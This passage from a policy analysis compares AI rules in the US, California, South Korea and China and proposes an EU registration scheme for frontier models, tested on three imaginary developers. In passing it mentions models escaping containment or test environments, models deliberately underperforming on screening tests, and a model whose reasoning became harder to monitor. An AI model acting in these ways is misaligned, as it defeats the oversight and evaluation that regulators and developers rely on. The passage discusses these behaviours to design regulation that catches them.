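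### What the federal bills would require

Bills in Congress that target Chinese models would mostly restrict or test them, without asking the developers for anything.

| Proposal | What it would do | What the foreign developer must disclose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open Source AI Leadership Act | Have the Commerce Department assess models from foreign adversaries and publish its findings | Nothing |
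| No Adversarial AI Act | Bar federal agencies from using them, with exceptions | Nothing |
| Huizenga's draft bill | Identify Chinese and Russian entities that copy American models and consider sanctions | Nothing |
| Bynum's defence amendment | Tie Defense Department contracts to an AI bill of materials | Nothing directly; contractors might have to ask |

The House Energy and Commerce Committee has approved the first bill, described by the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans. The Commerce Department's assessment would cover safeguards against misuse and chemical, biological and nuclear threats, among other things. MeriTalk describes the second bill, and Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) describes the third. The last, in Bynum's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, is closest to REACH because it would put pressure on the supplier through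 the customer.

A separate bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require safety evidence from large frontier developers. They would have to publish frameworks and risk reports and hire licensed auditors with access to company material, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It isn't clear that the bill would apply to a developer in Hangzhou. Even if it did, the auditors would need records kept in China, and Chinese data law could stop the company from sharing them with American officials.

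Congress is considering rules on safety evidence written with American developers in mind, and bans for Chinese developers. A ban on federal use gives a Chinese developer no reason to disclose anything, because disclosure wouldn't lift it. An exception for developers that supplied full test records would give them a reason. But Senator Tom Cotton, who wants a complete ban for agencies and their contractors, argues in a letter quoted by Semafor that auditing open-weight models gives only limited assurance.

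### What each market can get

| | California | New York | South Korea | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Population | 39 million | 20 million | 52 million | 1.4 billion |
| Someone answerable locally | Not required | Not known to be required | Domestic representative | In practice, a Chinese company |
| Existing evidence | Published summaries; confidential summaries on internal use | Published summaries | Risk results sent to the ministry | Filing with the internet regulator |
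| New evidence | Only what the developer's own framework promises | Much the same | Risk assessment, above 10²⁶ operations | Set tests, mostly of content |
| Check on whether it is true | Ban on false statements | Further rules possible | Investigations, mostly deferred | Officials test the model |
| Main sanction | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | About $20,000 | No release, or blocking |
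| Used on a foreign developer | No known case | Not yet in force | Anthropic named a representative | No known American filing |

Market size explains little of the difference between California's results and South Korea's. California has fewer people than South Korea but much more power over OpenAI, because its courts can reach the company's offices, staff and records. California would not have this advantage over Alibaba, so its results with local companies are poor evidence of what it could get from a foreign one. South Korea is closer to a typical importing country, and so far it has obtained one registered representative from a foreign developer.

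### More pressure or more paperwork

Suppose several markets demand the same evidence. A developer that refuses everywhere risks its profit in all of them, but it has to produce the evidence only once. If it would otherwise have to leave every market, it will disclose when:

π₁ + π₂ + … + πₙ > C + qH

Each π is the profit from one market, C is the cost of the evidence, and qH is the expected harm from what the evidence reveals. A developer might give up the South Korean market to keep a bad result private, but not the South Korean, European and Californian markets together.

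Joint demands work only if each government would exclude a developer that refused, and among these laws only China's makes market entry depend on disclosure. A second small fine won't persuade a company with billions in revenue to disclose. Joint demands can also raise qH, because a developer that expects South Korea to pass a bad result to the EU, or a California court to publish it, has more to lose from answering the first request.

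A developer can publish one transparency report to satisfy both California's and New York's laws, so a second law requiring such reports adds almost nothing. Anyone in Brussels or Seoul can read it too. The law firm Steptoe advises companies to consider SB 53 and the EU's rules for general-purpose models together.

Incident reports are more likely to produce extra paperwork. A developer may have between two and 15 days to report an incident in the EU, 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. Each report goes to a different recipient, and at least the EU and California define incidents differently. California can accept reporting under an equivalent federal rule, but SB 53 has no similar provision for a report made to the EU. A common form would save work without losing any evidence.

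Separate requests are most useful when regulators can compare the answers. The AI Office has asked OpenAI for every instance of a model breaching containment, and it can now compare the reply with the figure of more than 80 in the California complaint. The complaint and the reply may define an incident differently, but the AI Office can ask OpenAI to explain any gap. SB 53 lets California pass incident reports to the federal government and state agencies but doesn't mention foreign regulators, so for now the AI Office has to rely on what California makes public.

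## A registration rule for frontier models, tried on three developers

The AI Act gives the EU strong powers after a model goes on sale, and REACH requires a complete file before a chemical can be sold. A new rule could combine those powers with a similar filing requirement for models now classified as posing systemic risk. Most parts of this rule already have advocates, some of whom would go further.

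### A registration number before the first sale

A developer would send the AI Office a file of safety evidence and wait for a registration number before offering the model in the EU. Staff would have three weeks, as ECHA does, to check whether the file was complete. The AI Act has no such check before sale.

Some politicians have wanted full approval instead. In September 2023 the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed that developers of sophisticated general-purpose models obtain a licence from an independent body, which could audit them. According to *Artificial Intelligence between Transparency and Secrecy* (Spina Alì and Yu, 2021), the European Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI envisaged a central agency that would assess high-risk AI before release, using its source code and training data. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act left assessment to national certifiers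 and, more often, to the companies themselves. One reason was that a single agency would have needed expertise in every industry from finance to healthcare. That reason is much weaker for frontier models, because few companies make them and the AI Office already supervises them centrally.

Registration only requires the AI Office to confirm that the developer has done the listed work. A licence would require it to decide that the model is safe, which it can rarely do with the available tests.

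Developers would object to the delay. Suppose a company has European sales of $7.5 billion a year and a new model would raise them by 10%. During a three-week wait, it would lose only that increase, about $43 million, because its older models would stay on sale. The delay could also harm security if attackers elsewhere got the model while European defenders were still waiting. The AI Office could reduce that risk by letting cybersecurity agencies and a few other defenders use the model early.

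Developers also change their models often, so a three-week wait for every change would be unworkable. A minor update could go ahead with a notice to the AI Office if the developer repeated a few short tests and the results had not changed much.

### Tests that depend on capability

ClientEarth calls tonnage an unfit trigger for REACH's data requirements, and computing power has the same weakness. Capability is a better guide to danger, but unlike tonnage, it can be known only through testing. The rule would therefore need to start with short screening tests that determine how much further testing the developer must do.

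| Level | What puts a model there | What the file must contain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | More than 10²⁵ training operations, or designation by the Commission | Screening results, the exact model version, and a search of test records for incidents |
| 2 | Screening suggests that the model could help a novice make a weapon or carry out a simple cyberattack | Full capability tests, attacks on the safeguards, and alignment tests compared with the developer's previous model |
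| 3 | Screening can't rule out expert-level help, or escape from a test environment | Everything in level 2, work by outside evaluators inside the company, and a security inspection |

An unclear result would move a model up a level. Otherwise a developer could save money by testing badly, and a model that deliberately underperformed would get less scrutiny.

AI developers can't share test results as chemical companies do, because their models differ, but they could share the tests. The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026) reports that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called in September for international collaboration on testing frontier models. A common test suite would make results easier to compare, but developers might train their models on it, deliberately or not. The AI Office could publish half the questions and keep the rest secret.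 A model that did much better on the published half would probably have seen those questions in training.

Martino Lena thinks fixed safety standards are too optimistic because the technology changes so fast. Lena instead proposes a public list, owned by the AI Office, of the points in a model's life where developers have to make judgement calls. Developers would state what they decided at each point and why, and the Office could then see which companies were consistent outliers. One such judgement call was OpenAI's decision to release GPT-6 Astra although its reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI treated the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard and said it would not accept a further loss of monitorability.

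A list of decisions would help explain the test results, but it can't replace them, since a developer could explain clearly why it chose not to test for something. The rule should require both and let the AI Office replace outdated tests without new legislation. Someone has to write the tests, and the people who know most about testing often work for developers or depend on them for access. To limit the industry's influence, the AI Office could publish every company's comments on a proposed test and make the final decision itself.

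### Test plans, and Hungary's safety teams

REACH registrants need ECHA's approval before running certain large studies on animals. An AI developer would similarly need approval for expensive tests, such as a long study of whether novices can do dangerous laboratory work with a model's help, and for tests that could hurt outsiders, such as hacking tests on a computer with any route to the internet. A reviewer might have noticed the open internet connections behind the summer's incidents.

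The plan would also set the scoring rules in advance. A developer whose model produced three very different estimates, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's evaluation, couldn't report only the most favorable one. It could still add tests during testing, as good evaluators often do, but would have to label them as additions.

*Tanács Zoltán* (Bede, 2026) reports that an informal Hungarian paper from October 2026 suggests creating a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts. The team could take part in a company's development and testing of a model, assess the risks, and slow or stop work on a model it considered dangerous. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for independent outsiders to be involved in development and testing, but Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's science and technology minister, argues that voluntary promises by companies aren't enough.

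The team could see evidence that never appears in a Model Report, such as the results that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. But the EU can't send officials into a San Francisco laboratory without the company's consent, and perhaps the US government's. Officials who spend months working alongside a company's staff may also adopt the staff's view of the risks. And if an EU team approved a test that then went wrong, the company would blame the EU.

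Under the registration rule, outside evaluators would work inside the company only for level 3 models, and the AI Office could refuse a registration number to a developer that kept them out. The EU would have some leverage over any company that wanted to sell its model there, but no direct power to stop development.

### Who may read the file

The AI Act keeps most safety evidence confidential. Spina Alì and Yu, writing about the 2021 draft, proposed following the example of the European Medicines Agency, which publishes clinical data on the drugs it assesses. Anyone with a simple account can read the data on screen, but downloading them requires proof of identity. Drug companies can ask the agency to remove commercially confidential information, but the agency doesn't treat clinical trials as confidential by default.

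The AI version would give reviewers machine-readable files, since a printout of a training dataset is of little use. It might show them a random sample instead of the whole dataset. Reviewers would agree to confidentiality terms and might have to pay a deposit, which they would lose if they leaked anything. Publication could be delayed, perhaps by a year.

The scheme works well for trade secrets but less well for dangerous information. A method for getting weapons advice from a model may still work a year later, and a deposit wouldn't deter someone who wanted to build the weapon. A year is also too long for ordinary results, because by then the developer may have replaced the model. It would be better to publish scores on the day of release, give vetted researchers the methods, and keep the most dangerous transcripts in a secure room at the AI Office.

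### Checking the files and withdrawing the number

ClientEarth cites an estimate that perhaps 500 of about 26,000 registered chemicals are well understood, and blames this on REACH's reliance on whatever companies choose to submit. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, makes a related complaint about the AI Act and asks the EU to verify what developers declare.

The AI Office could compare a declared computing figure with records from the company that supplied the chips or rented them out. To verify test results, it would have to repeat some of the tests. If it did so for a randomly chosen fifth of registrations, plus any that looked suspicious, a developer registering four models a year would have a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴) of at least one random check. That would make careless testing risky, provided the checkers are good.

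Finding the checkers will be difficult. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen has said that proper testing needs highly qualified people, experience and enough time, according to InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для ШІ* (2026). Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* attributes the Office's trouble in building a team to low pay, slow procedures and pressure to represent all the member states. Registration fees could help. If developers registered 30 models a year at €500,000 each, the €15 million would pay for about 100 people at €150,000 each. The fee should be the same whatever the checkers find, so that the Office earns nothing extra by being lenient.

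If a check found the evidence inadequate, the AI Office could withdraw the number, which ECHA can't do for a chemical. The main difficulty is that withdrawal would also hurt European customers who depend on the model. Unless the danger was immediate, the Office could first stop the developer from taking new customers and give existing ones a few months to switch. It could also adapt ClientEarth's proposal that companies lose access to exemptions if they break certain reporting duties. For example, a developer that filed a misleading result might lose the right to release minor updates without waiting.

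### Cloud hosts and repositories as importers

The AI Act has no importer for general-purpose models, so European customers put little pressure on developers to comply. The new rule would make cloud platforms check that a model had a registration number before offering it to customers in the EU. Repositories, the websites where people download models, would make the same check before allowing downloads in the EU. McKernon and colleagues proposed a similar check by businesses that use frontier models, but far fewer companies host these models than use them.

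The EU's Digital Services Act already puts a milder duty on online marketplaces, which must collect and check basic identity details of the businesses that sell on them. The Act also bars governments from requiring hosts to monitor everything they store, and repositories hold huge numbers of small models that pose no comparable risk. The AI Office would therefore have to publish a list of the models that need a registration number, and hosts would check only those.

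Hosts also have useful evidence, such as records of customers they have suspended for misusing a model. ClientEarth wants everyone in a chemical's supply chain, and even competitors, to be required to answer questions from the authorities. A similar duty on cloud companies would give the AI Office some information from a source other than the developer.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft host other companies' models while selling their own. If hosts could judge a rival's safety file, they would see the rival's secrets and might have a reason to reject the file. Hosts should therefore see only the number and leave the evidence to the AI Office.

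### How the rule would work for three developers

The table shows the likely results for three imaginary companies, on the assumption that the AI Office has enough staff to run the scheme.

| | Closed model sold through an API | Open weights, no EU office | Strongest model kept in-house |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone answerable | Yes, the EU subsidiary | Yes, but a European business, not the developer | Only if the company sells another model in the EU |
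| Existing evidence | Yes | Little beyond what the developer publishes | Some, through the file for the other model |
| New evidence | Yes | Yes, from tests in Europe | Some, mainly from searching test records |
| True and sufficient evidence | Partly | Partly, for capabilities | Hardly ever |
| Main point of failure | Checking good results | Withdrawing the number | The trigger, because there is no sale |

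### A US company selling through an API

The first company is based in San Francisco and wants to sell a closed model through its own API and two cloud platforms. Its Irish subsidiary is the registrant, so a company in the EU is answerable from the start.

Screening puts the model at level 3. The company submits a test plan, including how it will count refusals and cheating, and lets outside evaluators into its offices. One alignment test goes badly. The company changes the model and repeats the test, but both results go into the file because the plan listed the test. The AI Office confirms that the file is complete and issues a number, and the cloud platforms begin selling access.

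The rule would make this company disclose more safety evidence than the AI Act does now. If the company withheld a required result, it would almost certainly lose its European sales of the new model, whereas now it only risks a fine. Refusing would therefore cost it much more than disclosing, unless a result was so bad that publicity would cost it more than the European market is worth.

The rule begins to fail when the AI Office checks favourable results. The Office can rerun the hacking tests and confirm the scores, but a clean record in the alignment tests wouldn't rule out rare misbehaviour in use. The file would be better evidence for comparing the new model with the company's previous one than for concluding that the new one is safe.

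The US government could also stop foreign evaluators from seeing the model. The AI Office might accept American evaluators who were independent of the company, if Washington let them share their findings. If Washington refused, the model would get no registration number and Europe would lose the product. It isn't clear whether European governments would accept losing a model their own companies badly wanted, or would press the AI Office to issue the number anyway.

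### A Chinese company that gives its model away

The second company, in Hangzhou, posts a model's parameters online for free. It has no staff or sales in Europe and doesn't apply for a registration number.

The first problem is knowing whether DeepSeek-V3 must be registered. Its training used only about a third of the computing power set as the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so a very capable model could escape a rule based only on computing power. But the AI Office can download DeepSeek-V3 and run the screening tests itself. If the results are worrying, the Commission can designate the model and put it on the list for hosts.

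The AI Office can also ask the developer for information. According to InternetUA, Virkkunen said in October that the Commission had sent such requests to OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. A developer with nothing to lose in Europe can ignore a request, and Chinese data law may prevent a Chinese one from answering fully.

The rule could then fall back on REACH's original method and let a European business register the foreign product. Suppose 30 companies and cloud hosts want to use the model. Their copies are identical, so one set of tests would cover them all, just as one set can cover a solvent made in several factories. If the tests cost €3 million, each company would pay €100,000. A company that joined later would buy a share, much as a chemical importer buys a letter of access.

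The group would be responsible for the file and would produce new evidence that any European university with enough computing power could reproduce. It would also have to test the model with its refusals removed, since anyone who downloads the model can remove them. The group couldn't supply the developer's training records, failed internal tests or incident reports, and people in Hangzhou might be the only ones who know if something strange happened during training.

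The companies might also decide that free riding was cheaper. A firm that downloaded the model and ran it on its own servers would be as hard to find as an importer of an unregistered cleaning fluid. Hosts could stop most casual downloads in Europe, but a determined user could get the file from a website elsewhere. If the AI Office later withdrew the number, cloud platforms would stop offering the model, but thousands of private copies would keep running. The rule would therefore do most of its good before the model spread. Because developers often release open-weight models without warning, the AI Office would have to run its screening tests within days.

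### A company that never sells its best model

The third company sells a fairly capable model in Europe but keeps a stronger one for its own researchers. The stronger model writes much of the company's code and helps design its successors. The company does not have to register this model because nobody outside the company can buy it.

The EU could partly close this gap by issuing a number for the weaker model only if the company also files information about the stronger one. The file would have to cover any more capable model the company used to build or run its European product, including the tests done before internal use, the security around the model, and every escape found in a search of the records. Some of this information already exists, since California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use.

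The company would object that the EU was regulating research in California through an unrelated product. This objection has some merit if the stronger model had nothing to do with the product, but much less if that model wrote the product's code. The company could also move the stronger model into a separate firm and claim that the two firms were unconnected, so the rule would have to cover the whole corporate group.

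Even a cooperative company would be hard to check. There would be no cloud host to question, no customers to complain, and no public API for outsiders to test. Evaluators could read the original records inside the company, but only with its permission. If it refused, the AI Office's only penalty would be to withhold the number for the weaker model. If the company sold nothing in the EU, the Office would have no leverage and perhaps no one to contact.

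Liability law could help here because it doesn't depend on a sale. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for EU rules on who is responsible when AI causes harm, including during testing and before commercial release. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 but later withdrew it. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence, but only about high-risk systems, so it might not have covered an in-house research model. A broader version could let the owner of a hacked German website demand the developer's logs. Such a law would work only after someone had suffered harm and traced it to the developer, and a judgment would be hard to enforce against a company with no European assets.

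The other route is an agreement with the developer's own government. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the open letter asks the EU to support a Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed. It also reports that Finland and Norway are leading a separate effort to create an international monitoring body, with support from the EU and 20 more countries. Either body would need permission from the company or the US government to examine an in-house model in San Francisco, and the US government opposes international regulation of AI.
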